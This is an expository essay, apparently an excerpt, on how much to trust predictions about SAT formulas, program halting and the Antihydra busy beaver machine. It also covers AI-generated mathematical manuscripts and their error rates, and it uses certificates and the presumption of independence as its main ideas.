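Some of the recorded answers were inferred from a program's track record. The solvers failed to settle 117 of the 600-variable formulas, and Xu and colleagues counted these as unsatisfiable because a second program had run on them without finding a solution for more than 100 times the longest it had taken to solve a satisfiable formula of that size. This is good evidence but doesn't prove that any of the 117 is unsatisfiable, and Xu and colleagues invited doubtful readers to ignore their results for the largest sizes.

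### NeuroSAT and the value of an assignment

Features that summarise a whole formula do not capture small changes well. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) built their training data from pairs of formulas that differ in one literal out of about a thousand, where one formula is satisfiable and the other is not. They made each pair by adding random clauses to a formula until a solver reported that it had become unsatisfiable. Every assignment that satisfies the earlier clauses must then make all the literals in the last clause false. Negating one of those literals makes the last clause true under those assignments, so the altered formula is satisfiable.

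If a predictor gives the same credence q to both formulas in such a pair, one satisfiable and one not, its squared errors are (1 − q)² and q². Their average is never below 1/4, the score from always answering 1/2. The balance of positive and negated literals and the number of clauses are almost no help in telling the two formulas apart.

Selsam and colleagues trained a neural network, NeuroSAT, on millions of these formulas. It represents each formula as a graph with a node for each literal and each clause. Each node holds a list of numbers and updates it using messages from its neighbours. After 26 rounds, the network combines the literals' lists into one answer for the formula. It was right on 85% of test formulas with 40 variables (96% of the unsatisfiable ones and 73% of the satisfiable ones).

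Selsam and colleagues labelled each training formula only as satisfiable or unsatisfiable, but they could often recover a satisfying assignment from the network's internal numbers. When the network's output was "satisfiable", the lists for the literals usually fell into two clusters. The researchers treated first one cluster and then the other as the true literals, and checked the two resulting assignments. This produced a satisfying assignment for 70% of the satisfiable formulas.

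The table applies these rates to 500 satisfiable and 500 unsatisfiable formulas, and assumes that decoding succeeded only where the network had answered "satisfiable".

| Outcome | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Share satisfiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Satisfiable", assignment found | 350 | 0 | 100% |
| "Satisfiable", no assignment found | 15 | 20 | 43% |
| "Unsatisfiable" | 135 | 480 | 22% |

Before decoding, a "satisfiable" answer warrants a credence of about 95%, since 365 of the 385 formulas that receive it are satisfiable. That credence rises to certainty if decoding works and drops to about 43% if it fails, although the figures are rounded and the row for failed decoding is small. An "unsatisfiable" answer warrants a credence of 78% and gives the user nothing to check.

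A satisfying assignment is a *certificate*, a short object that proves the answer for one instance. Once someone has checked it against every clause, they know the formula is satisfiable, whatever distribution it came from and even if NeuroSAT were wrong 99% of the time. Selsam and colleagues also tried the trained network on 4,888 satisfiable formulas that encoded graph puzzles, unlike its training data, and decoded satisfying assignments for 85% of them. The network's accuracy on the original test formulas didn't guarantee this result, but each assignment it found still proved that its formula was satisfiable.

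Proving that a formula is unsatisfiable requires ruling out every assignment, and no known kind of proof is short for all unsatisfiable formulas. NeuroSAT never became highly confident that a formula was unsatisfiable. It usually answered "unsatisfiable" with low confidence until it found a satisfying assignment, so that answer mainly indicates that it had not found one.

Selsam and colleagues reversed this behaviour by training the same kind of network on formulas in which every unsatisfiable example contained one of three small contradictions. This version was right on the whole test set, and they could usually identify the literals involved in the contradiction from its internal numbers, which helps a solver construct a proof. But they thought that the network had memorised the three patterns. Its perfect test record is no evidence about a formula that is unsatisfiable for some other reason.

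### Graph networks and language models since 2023

Later work has improved on NeuroSAT without removing its dependence on the test distribution. *G4SATBench* (2023), a benchmark by Zhaoyu Li, Jinpei Guo and Xujie Si, showed that graph networks predicted satisfiability well on most of its easy and medium-sized collections. The exception among the medium-sized ones was the collection built from pairs of formulas that differ in one literal.

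Skenderi and colleagues compared graph networks with conventional search methods on formulas with up to 256 variables and between 3 and 5 clauses per variable. They scored each method by the share of satisfiable formulas for which it found a satisfying assignment. They also estimated the highest ratio of clauses to variables at which each method would usually succeed on very large formulas. Their results include 4-SAT, in which every clause has four literals.

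| Method | 3-SAT formulas solved | 4-SAT formulas solved | Highest ratio for large 3-SAT formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5% | 47.5% | 3.8 |
| QuerySAT, a later graph network | 92.4% | 66.6% | 4.1 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8% | 82.6% | 4.1 |
| Focused Metropolis search | 99.98% | 95.2% | 4.2 |

The last two methods change one variable at a time and involve no learning. The percentages may be slightly too high for every method, because Skenderi and colleagues counted a formula as satisfiable only if at least one of the methods had solved it. They also don't measure how well the networks recognise unsatisfiable formulas. *A Geometric Perspective on the Difficulties of Learning GNN-based SAT Solvers* (Skenderi, 2025) tested NeuroSAT only on 3-SAT formulas near the threshold, and the network found assignments for 69%. Skenderi's explanation is that in a densely connected formula,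 information about distant variables has to pass through a few narrow links in the graph, and the network cannot compress it enough.

A high score can also measure something other than satisfiability. In *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction*, Gal, Ascher and Haber (2026) label their training data without a solver by choosing each answer before building the formula. For a satisfiable formula, they pick an assignment and write clauses that it makes true. For an unsatisfiable one, they include the eight clauses with every sign pattern on the same three variables, which no assignment can satisfy together, and then add other clauses.

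One network trained on 10,000 formulas produced assignments that made 99.0% of the clauses true in satisfiable test formulas and 98.4% in unsatisfiable ones. An assignment that makes nearly all the clauses true is therefore weak evidence that the formula is satisfiable.

A network that only passes messages along the graph cannot distinguish some satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (Peltonen and Wattenhofer, 2026) gives an example with three variables and two literals per clause. One formula requires x₁ = x₃, x₁ ≠ x₂ and x₂ ≠ x₃, and is satisfied when x₁ and x₃ are true and x₂ is false. The other replaces the last condition with x₂ = x₃, which makes it unsatisfiable. In both formulas, every literal occurs in exactly two clauses, so all literals receive identical messages in every round and the network gives both formulas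 the same answer.

Peltonen and Wattenhofer prove that similar pairs of 3-SAT formulas exist even for much more powerful ways of comparing graphs. Random formulas rarely cause this difficulty. In their experiments, industrial formulas caused it more often, so success on random formulas could conceal the problem.

Language models, which receive the formula as text, have had trouble with much smaller cases. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) tested them on formulas with at most ten variables, and so at most 1,024 assignments. Near the threshold, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models were right only about 10% of the time when they had to find a satisfying assignment or report that none existed. DeepSeek R1, which writes out a long search before answering, did far better.

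Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested twelve models, including GPT-5. On random formulas with 75 variables, most were nearly always right at 3.5 clauses per variable and nearly always wrong at 5 or more, because they tended to answer "satisfiable" whatever the formula. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) warns of the same bias and requires models to supply an assignment that a program can check.

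Zhang and colleagues then searched for the rare unsatisfiable formulas with between 3.5 and 4 clauses per variable, and edited each one slightly to make a satisfiable partner. They counted a pair as correct only if a model was right about both formulas. A model that always answers "satisfiable" scores 0, and guessing by coin toss scores 25% on average. At 25 variables, models without extended reasoning typically scored below 20%, while GPT-5 scored 79%. GPT-5's score fell to 35% at 50 variables, where most of its runs timed out. These figures probably understate what models released in 2026 can do, and a model with access to a computer can run an ordinary solver instead. The drop from near-perfect accuracy on random formulas to worse than coin tosses on pairs still matters, because a random test at the same ratio would rarely include the formulas used in the pairs.

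### The Pythagorean formulas for 7824 and 7825

Researchers can make such pairs by perturbing formulas until a neural solver fails or by encoding a question about the solver's own errors. Number theory also provides a pair that is defined without reference to any predictor. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Suppose we colour every number from 1 to n red or blue and want no triple to be all one colour. *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek, 2016) showed that this is possible for n = 7824 and impossible for n = 7825.

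The problem translates directly into 3-SAT. Let the variable x_k be true if k is red. Each triple gives two clauses, (x_a or x_b or x_c) and (not-x_a or not-x_b or not-x_c), which together prevent it from being all blue or all red. Call the resulting formula F(n). F(7825) contains F(7824) and adds fourteen clauses, because 7825 is the largest member of seven triples, such as 625² + 7800² = 7825². It also adds two variables, one for 7825 and one for 7313, which belongs to no triple whose members are all below 7825.

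| | F(7824) | F(7825) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable? | yes | no |
| Variables | 6,492 | 6,494 |
| Clauses | 18,930 | 18,944 |
| Clauses per variable | 2.916 | 2.917 |
| Imbalance of signs | 0 | 0 |

The imbalance is exactly 0 because each triple uses its three variables once in plain form and once negated. The other feature in the tree of Xu and colleagues doesn't separate the formulas either. In the relaxed problem, setting every variable to 1/2 is permitted and is as good as any other solution, because the two clauses for a triple always add up to 3. The variables' distances from the nearest whole number then do not vary. If the program returns this solution, the tree puts both formulas in leaf C and predicts "unsatisfiable", which is wrong for F(7824). The threshold rule predicts "satisfiable" for both, which is wrong for F(7825).

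A predictor is smooth if a small change in its features produces only a small change in its credence. Suppose a feature averages some value between 0 and 1 over all the clauses, and adding new clauses leaves the old values unchanged. Adding fourteen clauses to 18,930 then moves the average by at most 0.00074. A fall in credence from 0.9 to 0.1 would be more than a thousand times as large. A smooth predictor therefore gives both formulas nearly the same credence, and its average squared error on the pair cannot be much below 1/4. A predictor with a sharp jump between the two could be right about both, but these features give no reason to put the jump at 7825.

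Arithmetic fixes every clause in both formulas, so neither is a draw from the random distribution. Each clause also has a partner with all its signs reversed, a pattern that would essentially never hold throughout a random formula of this size. Random formulas this large with 2.92 clauses per variable are almost always satisfiable, but that frequency doesn't justify being nearly certain that F(7825) is satisfiable, because it describes formulas without this structure.

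One could use the formulas F(1), F(2), F(3) and so on as a reference class instead. Each contains all the clauses of the one before, so once a formula is unsatisfiable, every later one is too. Of the first 10,000 formulas, 78.24% are satisfiable, and a predictor that always answers 0.7824 is perfectly calibrated on them. But it assigns the same credence to F(7824), the last satisfiable formula, and F(7825), the first unsatisfiable one, and calculating the 78.24% requires knowing where that change occurs.

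A list of colours is a certificate that F(7824) is satisfiable, and a computer can check it against all 9,465 triples in well under a second. Heule, Kullmann and Marek needed about two days on 800 processor cores to show that F(7825) is unsatisfiable, and their proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. Nobody can read a proof that long, so anyone confident in the result has to trust the programs that checked the proof.

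## Halting decided for almost all programs but not for one

Heule, Kullmann and Marek knew before they started on F(7825) that their computation would end, because a formula has only finitely many assignments. No such limit applies to the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. If a program stops, running it will show that, but watching it run for a year without stopping doesn't show whether it eventually will. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm solves this problem for every program. He showed how to build, from any proposed algorithm, a program that the algorithm gets wrong.

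Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. For any one program, though, either the algorithm that always answers "halts" or the one that always answers "runs forever" is right, although we may not know which. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, discusses testers, which are algorithms that answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know" and are never wrong. Every tester leaves infinitely many programs undecided. If it left only finitely many, someone could add the missing answers to its code and get a tester that decides every program, which Turing proved impossible. But for each program, there is a tester with the correct answer built in. These facts don't rule out a tester that decides nearly all programs.

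### Machines that fall off the tape

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013, first published in 2006) describe such a tester for Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer, in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*. A Turing machine has n states and a head that moves along a tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1. For each combination of state and symbol, the program specifies what to write, whether to move left or right, and whether to halt or which state to enter next. A program therefore has 2n instructions with 4(n + 1) options each, which gives (4(n + 1))^(2n) possible programs. For n = 6, that is about 2.3 × 10^17.

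The *asymptotic density* of a set of programs is the limit, as n grows, of the fraction of n-state programs that belong to the set. A set of density one contains more than 99% of n-state programs once n is large enough, and the same holds for any other percentage below 100, but the set can still omit infinitely many programs. The composite numbers, for example, have density one among the whole numbers even though they omit the infinitely many primes.

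In Hamkins and Miasnikov's model, the tape has a left end, where the head starts. If the head tries to move left from the leftmost cell, it falls off and the computation ends, which they don't count as halting. Their tester runs a program until it halts, its head falls off, or it returns to a state it has already been in, which takes at most n steps. In the first two cases, the tester outputs the answer. If a state repeats, the tester stops without one.

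We can see why the algorithm rarely fails to give an answer by treating each instruction as chosen at random when the machine first uses it. If the number of states n is very large, the machine almost always enters a new state at each of its first k steps. In a new state it is equally likely to move left or right, so the head follows a random walk. George Pólya proved that such a walk, starting at the end of a one-way tape, falls off with probability one. Hamkins and Miasnikov therefore choose k large enough that the walk almost always falls off within k steps, and then choose n large enough that a state almost never repeats in that time.

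The share of programs settled approaches 100% slowly. A random walk still has about an 8% chance of being on the tape after 100 steps. For large n, the tester leaves roughly 0.82/n^(1/4) of all n-state programs undecided, so it settles 99% of them only when n reaches about 45 million. With six states it settles 71% of programs, made up of 55% that fall off the tape and 16% that halt.

A predictor could do just as well in the limit without running any programs. Almost every machine falls off the tape, so halting programs have density zero, and a predictor that always assigns halting a probability of 0 has a Brier score that approaches zero. If falling off counted as halting, always assigning a probability of 1 would work instead. This choice of convention makes no difference to any program written for a purpose, but it changes the base rate of halting from 0 to 1.

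The tester can't settle most programs written for a purpose. One example is a machine that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture says that there is no such number, so the machine halts only if the conjecture is false. A competent programmer would keep the head away from the edge, and the machine must return to earlier states because it repeats the same check on each number. So the tester gives up after a few steps, and its high success rate doesn't help with the conjecture. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (Calude and Desfontaines, 2015) observes that density gives no guidance about a program outside the decided set, because the halting and non-halting programs there both have density zero.

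### How the programming language changes the result

The proof fails on a tape that is infinite in both directions, because there is no edge to fall off. Hamkins and Miasnikov left open whether the theorem holds there, and *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) described the question as still open. A weaker result holds for every kind of tape. Each instruction avoids the halt state with probability n/(n + 1), so the probability that all 2n of them avoid it approaches 1/e², or about 13.5%, as n grows. These programs contain no instruction to halt, so a tester can decide whether they halt by reading the code.

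Renumbering programs can determine whether near-perfect success at deciding halting is possible, even if what the programs can do stays the same. Calude and Desfontaines construct languages in which each whole number is a program. In what we can call the squares language, the number y² runs the yth program on some standard list, and any number that isn't a square halts at once. In another, the repeating language, odd numbers all run program 1, numbers divisible by 2 but not by 4 run program 2, numbers divisible by 4 but not by 8 run program 3, and so on.

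| Number | Squares language | Repeating language |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | program 1 | program 1 |
| 2 | halts at once | program 2 |
| 3 | halts at once | program 1 |
| 4 | program 2 | program 3 |
| 5 | halts at once | program 1 |
| 6 | halts at once | program 2 |
| 7 | halts at once | program 1 |
| 8 | halts at once | program 4 |
| 9 | program 3 | program 1 |

Both languages can express every program on the list. In the squares language, a tester that recognises non-squares succeeds on a set of density one, because the fraction of numbers that are squares tends to zero. In the repeating language, program m takes up a fraction 1/2^m of all numbers, so any set of density one contains a copy of every program. A tester that decided halting on such a set could decide it for any program by finding a copy in the set, which contradicts Turing's theorem.

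Valmari gives a more familiar version of the squares language. In his invented language SpaciousC++, a program runs as ordinary C++ if the first half of its characters are spaces, and otherwise halts immediately, so almost all programs halt immediately. He calls this "an anomaly stealing the result", since the theorem is true for a reason unrelated to the difficulty of deciding whether a program halts. Hamkins and Miasnikov give a similar warning about their own subject. If texts with syntax errors count as programs that do nothing, then almost every C++ program does nothing.

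Bienvenu and colleagues exclude such padding by considering only *optimal* languages. A language is optimal if, for every program in another language, it has a program that gives the same output and is at most a fixed number of bits longer. The squares language is not optimal because squaring a number doubles its length. In an optimal language, any algorithm's error rate on programs of up to n bits stays above some positive number once n is large enough.

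The proof uses the number of halting programs of up to n bits. Anyone who knows this number can run all the programs side by side, wait until that many have stopped, and conclude that the rest never will. They then have every output these programs produce and can name a string that isn't among them. If the number could be written in far fewer than n bits, this procedure would be a program of at most n bits that outputs that string, which is impossible. But an algorithm that decided halting with a tiny error rate would make such a short description possible, because its count of halting programs would be nearly right and only the small correction would need to be written down.

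The bound also covers randomized algorithms, so it applies to predictors. Let an algorithm answer "halts" with probability p(x), the predictor's credence that program x halts. Its chance of error on x is |p(x) − T(x)|. If the average chance of error stays above δ, the predictor's Brier score stays above δ², so no predictor's score can approach zero in an optimal language.

Even the base rate is hard to obtain. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that the fraction of programs of up to n bits that halt has no limit as n grows. For each n, some fraction b of these programs halt, and a predictor that always answers b is perfectly calibrated on them, though uninformative. But anyone who could calculate b could also work out exactly how many of the programs halt, and from that number determine whether each one does.

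### Antihydra

The busy beaver project, an online collaboration, tries to determine whether each Turing machine of a given size halts when started on a two-way tape full of zeros. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting from that start. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) reports the project's proof that BB(5) is 47,176,870. To find BB(6), the project has to determine which six-state machines halt, and BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 608 as undetermined on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once.

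Antihydra is one unsettled machine. A project member known as mxdys reported its erratic behaviour in June 2024, and another, Racheline, soon worked out the arithmetic behind it. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, state the rule in terms of two blocks of ones that the machine repeatedly lengthens or shortens. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* also gives a simpler version with a number h, starting at 8, and a counter c, starting at 0. At each step, c goes up by 2 if h is even and down by 1 if h is odd, and then h becomes 3h/2, rounded down. The machine halts if c ever reaches −1, that is, if there have been more than twice as many odd values of h as even ones.

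| Steps of the rule | h | c | Chance of ever halting, estimated from c alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 61.8% |
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 23.6% |
| 2 | 18 | 4 | 9.0% |
| 3 | 27 | 6 | 3.4% |
| 4 | 40 | 5 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 60 | 7 | 2.1% |
| 6 | 90 | 9 | 0.8% |

Project members have followed the rule for 2^38 steps, or about 275 billion. By then h has about 48 billion digits and c is above 2^37, or about 137 billion. Antihydra has not halted, and nobody has proved that it never will.

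Similar rules appear in the Collatz conjecture, which is still unproved. It says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number x with 3x + 1 leads to 1 from every positive starting value. Project members call a machine a *cryptid* if its halting depends on a hard problem of this kind. Dos Santos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, used a language model to find exact arithmetic rules for eleven more six-state machines, and proved the rules correct in the proof-checking language Lean. They provisionally call these machines cryptids too. Such a rule makes a machine much faster to simulate and replaces the question about its tape with one about numbers, which may be no easier to answer.

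### Where 0.618 comes from

The percentages in the table treat each new value of h as equally likely to be odd or even, like the toss of a coin. The counter then follows a random walk with steps of +2 and −1. Let r be the chance that the counter ever falls one below its present value. With probability 1/2 it does so on the next step. Otherwise it rises by 2 and must then fall by three in total. It never falls by more than one at a time, so this requires three separate falls of one, each with chance r. Hence

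r = 1/2 + r³/2, or r³ − 2r + 1 = 0, which factorises as (r − 1)(r² + r − 1) = 0.

The solutions that could be probabilities are 1 and (√5 − 1)/2, which is about 0.618. Let r_k be the chance of a fall of one within k steps, so r_0 = 0. If the first step is a rise, a fall of one within k + 1 steps requires each of the three falls to take at most k steps, so r_(k+1) is at most 1/2 + r_k³/2. If r_k is no more than 0.618, then r_(k+1) is no more than 1/2 + 0.618³/2, which is 0.618 again. The chance therefore never exceeds 0.618, which rules out 1. This fits the counter's average rise of half a unit per step, which means it may well drift upwards and never fall below its starting value.

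A counter at c needs c + 1 falls of one to reach −1, so the chance of halting is 0.618^(c + 1). This estimate favours halting at the start, but after 2^38 steps it is below 3 × 10^−28,723,042,565. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* uses an earlier calculation to give a bound of 10^−200,000,000, which corresponds to a counter of about a billion. Brubaker's *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra* uses the word "probviously" for such cases. The mathematician John Conway coined it for claims that seem obvious because of probability but that nobody can prove.

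Unlike the credences for 3-SAT formulas, this one does not come from counting how many similar programs halt. However, the coin-toss model is exact for the population of programs that use the same rule with different starting values of h. Among any 2^k consecutive starting values, each possible pattern of k odd or even values occurs exactly once. This is because if h is 2m or 2m + 1, the next value is 3m or 3m + 1, and multiplying by 3 only rearranges the remainders on division by a power of 2. So exactly nine of any 16 consecutive starting values lead to a halt within four steps, and the share that halts within k steps approaches 61.8% as k grows. For example, the starting value 6 leads to a halt because the values 6, 9, 13 and 19 take the counter to 2, 1, 0 and −1.

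Someone who knew only that a machine used this rule with an unknown starting value could take 61.8% as their credence by direct inference. But Antihydra starts at 8, and the open question is now about the particular 48-billion-digit number that h has reached. Nobody drew that number at random, so treating the values that follow it as coin tosses needs some other justification.

### The presumption of independence

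Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) offer a general defence of such estimates in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. They propose that if we know the average values of two quantities but nothing about how the quantities are related, we estimate the average of their product by multiplying the two averages. For Antihydra, let each future value of h count as 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even. If we estimate each of these at 1/2 and know of no connection between them, we estimate the chance of three odd values in a row at 1/8. Repeating this for every path that takes the counter to −1 and summing the results gives 0.618^(c + 1).

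Arguments of this kind can be good without being proofs. A valid proof stays valid whatever else we learn, whereas an estimate based on presumed independence should change when someone finds a connection. For example, the bettor's method of multiplying one factor for each prime needs a correction for large primes, but it still works for small ones.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu want an algorithm, a *heuristic estimator*, that does this systematically. It would take a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, return an estimate, and revise that estimate as it received more arguments. Its estimates should also be consistent with one another. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms. The main question they leave open is whether any algorithm can accept the sound arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones. The estimate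 for Antihydra therefore rests on a style of reasoning that mathematicians use often and successfully but have not reduced to rules.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Neyman, Xu and two colleagues, 2024) adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If a known argument showed that the coin-toss estimate was too low for Antihydra, a good estimator would already have raised the estimate. This standard can apply to a single expression. The paper also explores another standard, accuracy, which requires the average error to be zero over a distribution of expressions, so anyone applying it must again choose a distribution.

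In *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Neyman (2025) makes the related conjecture that whenever a logic circuit has a certain property that a random circuit would almost never have, there is a short piece of advice with which a fast algorithm can recognise that circuit as unusual. Antihydra is not one of these circuits, but similar reasoning suggests that if it halts, there is a structural reason for the long excess of odd values that halting would require. Nobody has found such a reason, which is some evidence against halting, though perhaps not much, because a reason can exist and be hard to find. Logical inductors also learn not to expect non-halting programs to stop soon, but they do so by trading rather than by multiplying probabilities.

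### The objection that the steps are not random

The coin tosses describe what someone who hasn't calculated the later values of h knows about them. Antihydra's steps are deterministic, since each value of h fixes the next, and the machine either halts or doesn't. We can still give odds on whether it halts, just as we can give odds on digits of π we haven't calculated, although those are also fixed.

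Determinism is a more serious problem if it produces a pattern that the coin-toss model misses. If h starts at 0, it stays at 0, which is even, so the counter rises forever, but the model gives this machine a 61.8% chance of halting. Antihydra shows no pattern this simple. After 2^38 coin tosses the counter would on average be at 2^37, and the real counter is slightly above that.

This record doesn't rule out a later change. For every finite sequence of odd and even values, some starting value of h produces it. So some number gives the same sequence of odd and even values as 8 for the first 2^38 steps, then only odd values until the counter reaches −1. This number differs from 8 by a multiple of 2^(2^38), so it is far too large to arise by accident as the starting value of a small machine, but simulating 2^38 steps would not distinguish it from 8.

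A proof would have to rule out such a change for 8 itself. BusyBeaverWiki links the problem to an old question of Kurt Mahler's about the fractional parts of ξ(3/2)^n, where ξ is a fixed number. Mathematicians would like to show that these fractional parts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which could help to show that h is even half the time in the long run. That would not quite prove that Antihydra runs forever, because an enormous streak of odd values could still occur at some point.

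The possibility of an unknown pattern also limits how small a sensible credence can be. Someone who gives a probability of one in a million to some such pattern making Antihydra halt must give halting at least that probability, however many more steps the project simulates and however small 0.618^(c + 1) becomes. The chance of an error in the simulation sets a similar limit. The figure with 28 billion zeros is the probability of halting within the coin-toss model, and it is too extreme to use as a credence about the machine itself.

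In Brubaker's account, the five-state champion's rule starts with x = 0 and halts when x leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3. One would expect this to take about three checks, but it took fifteen. If the remainders were random, the chance of lasting that long would be (2/3)^14, or about 0.3%. However, this machine is famous because it ran longer than every other five-state machine that halts, and among so many machines some were bound to last this long by chance. Selection affects Antihydra differently. The project still studies it because it has not halted, which explains its survival so far but gives no reason to expect more odd values from now on.

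The coin-toss model doesn't always lead to near-certainty. BusyBeaverWiki estimates that one six-state machine has a 2/5 chance of halting and a 3/5 chance of settling into a repeating pattern that moves along the tape. The exact figure would matter to someone betting on that machine, and a record of similar estimates would help show whether to trust it. The wiki lists cryptids that probably halt and others that probably don't, but such a record would be slow to build because the expected running times can be far beyond any simulation and claims of non-halting need proofs.

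There may be no proof of whether Antihydra halts. Conway showed in 1972 that no algorithm can settle all problems of a generalised Collatz type, and Dos Santos and colleagues mention, as speculation, that some cryptids might lie at the edge of what the standard axioms of set theory can prove. If Antihydra halts, its finished computation is a proof that it does. So if neither outcome can be proved from the axioms, Antihydra runs forever, and anyone who bet that it would is right but can never collect by producing a proof from those axioms.

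## One theorem from a batch written by a language model

Nobody has offered a proof that Antihydra runs forever, but hundreds of other open problems now have what look like proofs, which few people have checked. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced by an unreleased language model and grouped into 372 families of related results, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Some come with a machine-checkable proof in Lean. Someone who wants to rely on a theorem without one can spend weeks reading the manuscript or ask how often such manuscripts are right.

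### The errors found so far

About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to the repository figure reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, roughly 156 have a Lean proof and 216 do not. A company representative said that OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

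A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) points out that none of the three had a Lean proof. According to Fakti, OpenAI said an internal audit found the error, while Infobae credits outside experts. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, repairing a proof in some and only updating a citation in one.

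Neither OpenAI nor its critics appear to have published an error rate for the batch. Dividing the 17 affected manuscripts by 722 gives 2.4%, but this counts only the problems people found within a day, some of them minor. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

An error rate would also depend on what counts as an error. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking tool, OSVerify, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that claimed progress on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision. The error rate is therefore 100% if we count manuscripts with a nontrivial mistake and 0% if we count manuscripts whose main conclusions failed. The *Notes* also do not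 present the eleven as a random sample of OpenAI's work.

A theorem can be true even if its proof can't be repaired. Let v be the probability that the proof is sound or repairable, and let t be the probability that the theorem is true if the proof is neither. The credence in the theorem should then be v + (1 − v)t. Suppose v is 70%. For a conjecture that experts already believed, t might be 90%, which gives a credence of 97%. The October batch also includes a claimed counterexample to Hadwiger's conjecture, a statement about colouring graphs that many mathematicians expected to be true. For a claim like that, t might be 10%, which gives 73%. The same batch record therefore supports different credences in the two theorems, even if their proofs are equally reliable.

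### The theorems that have no Lean proof

A Lean proof is a certificate, like a satisfying assignment for a 3-SAT formula, so the person who runs the checker doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof. They do have to make sure that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. Even careful people can get this translation wrong. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes a project whose members translated 50 published theorems into Lean by hand and reviewed the results. Later audits with language models found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In seven other cases, the published theorem was false because the paper omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one.

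A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found another kind of mismatch in OpenAI's September solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the Lean code does not match the accompanying paper, although Hansen thinks the code contains a solution. Someone who trusts the Lean proof may therefore be right about the theorem but have no assurance that the written argument is correct.

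The theorems with Lean proofs are not a random sample of the batch. Attempts to formalise a faulty proof tend to fail at the fault, so faulty proofs are more common among the manuscripts without Lean code. Suppose every formalised result is correct and a fraction e of all the main results is wrong. The error rate among the 58% without Lean proofs is then e/0.58, about 1.7 times the rate for the batch. If 5% of the batch were wrong, the rate for theorems without a Lean proof would be 8.6%.

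A missing Lean proof is stronger evidence against a theorem if someone tried to write one and failed than if nobody tried. The proof may also be missing only because Lean's library lacks the necessary background, and coverage seems to vary by subject. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. According to Infobae, he told *New Scientist* that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof.

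Fame doesn't seem to keep a result from being formalised. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 families chosen for the prominence of their problems and labelled the main result as formalised in 19 of them, but did not run the Lean code. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about the difficulty of approximate computation, has Lean code, but the claim that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions does not.

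*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) recounts that OpenAI published ten results in August 2026, all with Lean proofs. Even if all ten are correct, this earlier record is little evidence of how often the model's unformalised proofs are correct.

### A hypothetical batch with ten remarkable claims

The error rate among the published results also depends on how many problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results that it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. As a hypothetical example, if the model correctly solved 335 of them, and wrote wrong proofs that passed OpenAI's checks for 1% of the other 3,665, then 37 of the 372 results would be wrong, or about 10%. Sutherland has asked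 OpenAI to publish the problems that its model could not solve.

Readers also don't choose theorems at random. Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, begins her report on the release with the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a claim about the zeros of a function that governs how the primes are distributed. The claim is that the important zeros all lie in a strip around the line where the full Riemann hypothesis places them. If correct, it is one of the most surprising results in the batch.

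Suppose a batch of 100 claims has 90 routine ones with a 2% error rate and 10 remarkable ones with a 30% error rate. The expected number of errors is 1.8 + 3 = 4.8. Suppose also that 40 of the routine claims and two of the remarkable ones have Lean proofs, and that all 42 are correct.

| Claims | Number | Expected errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole batch | 100 | 4.8 | 4.8% |
| Remarkable | 10 | 3 | 30% |
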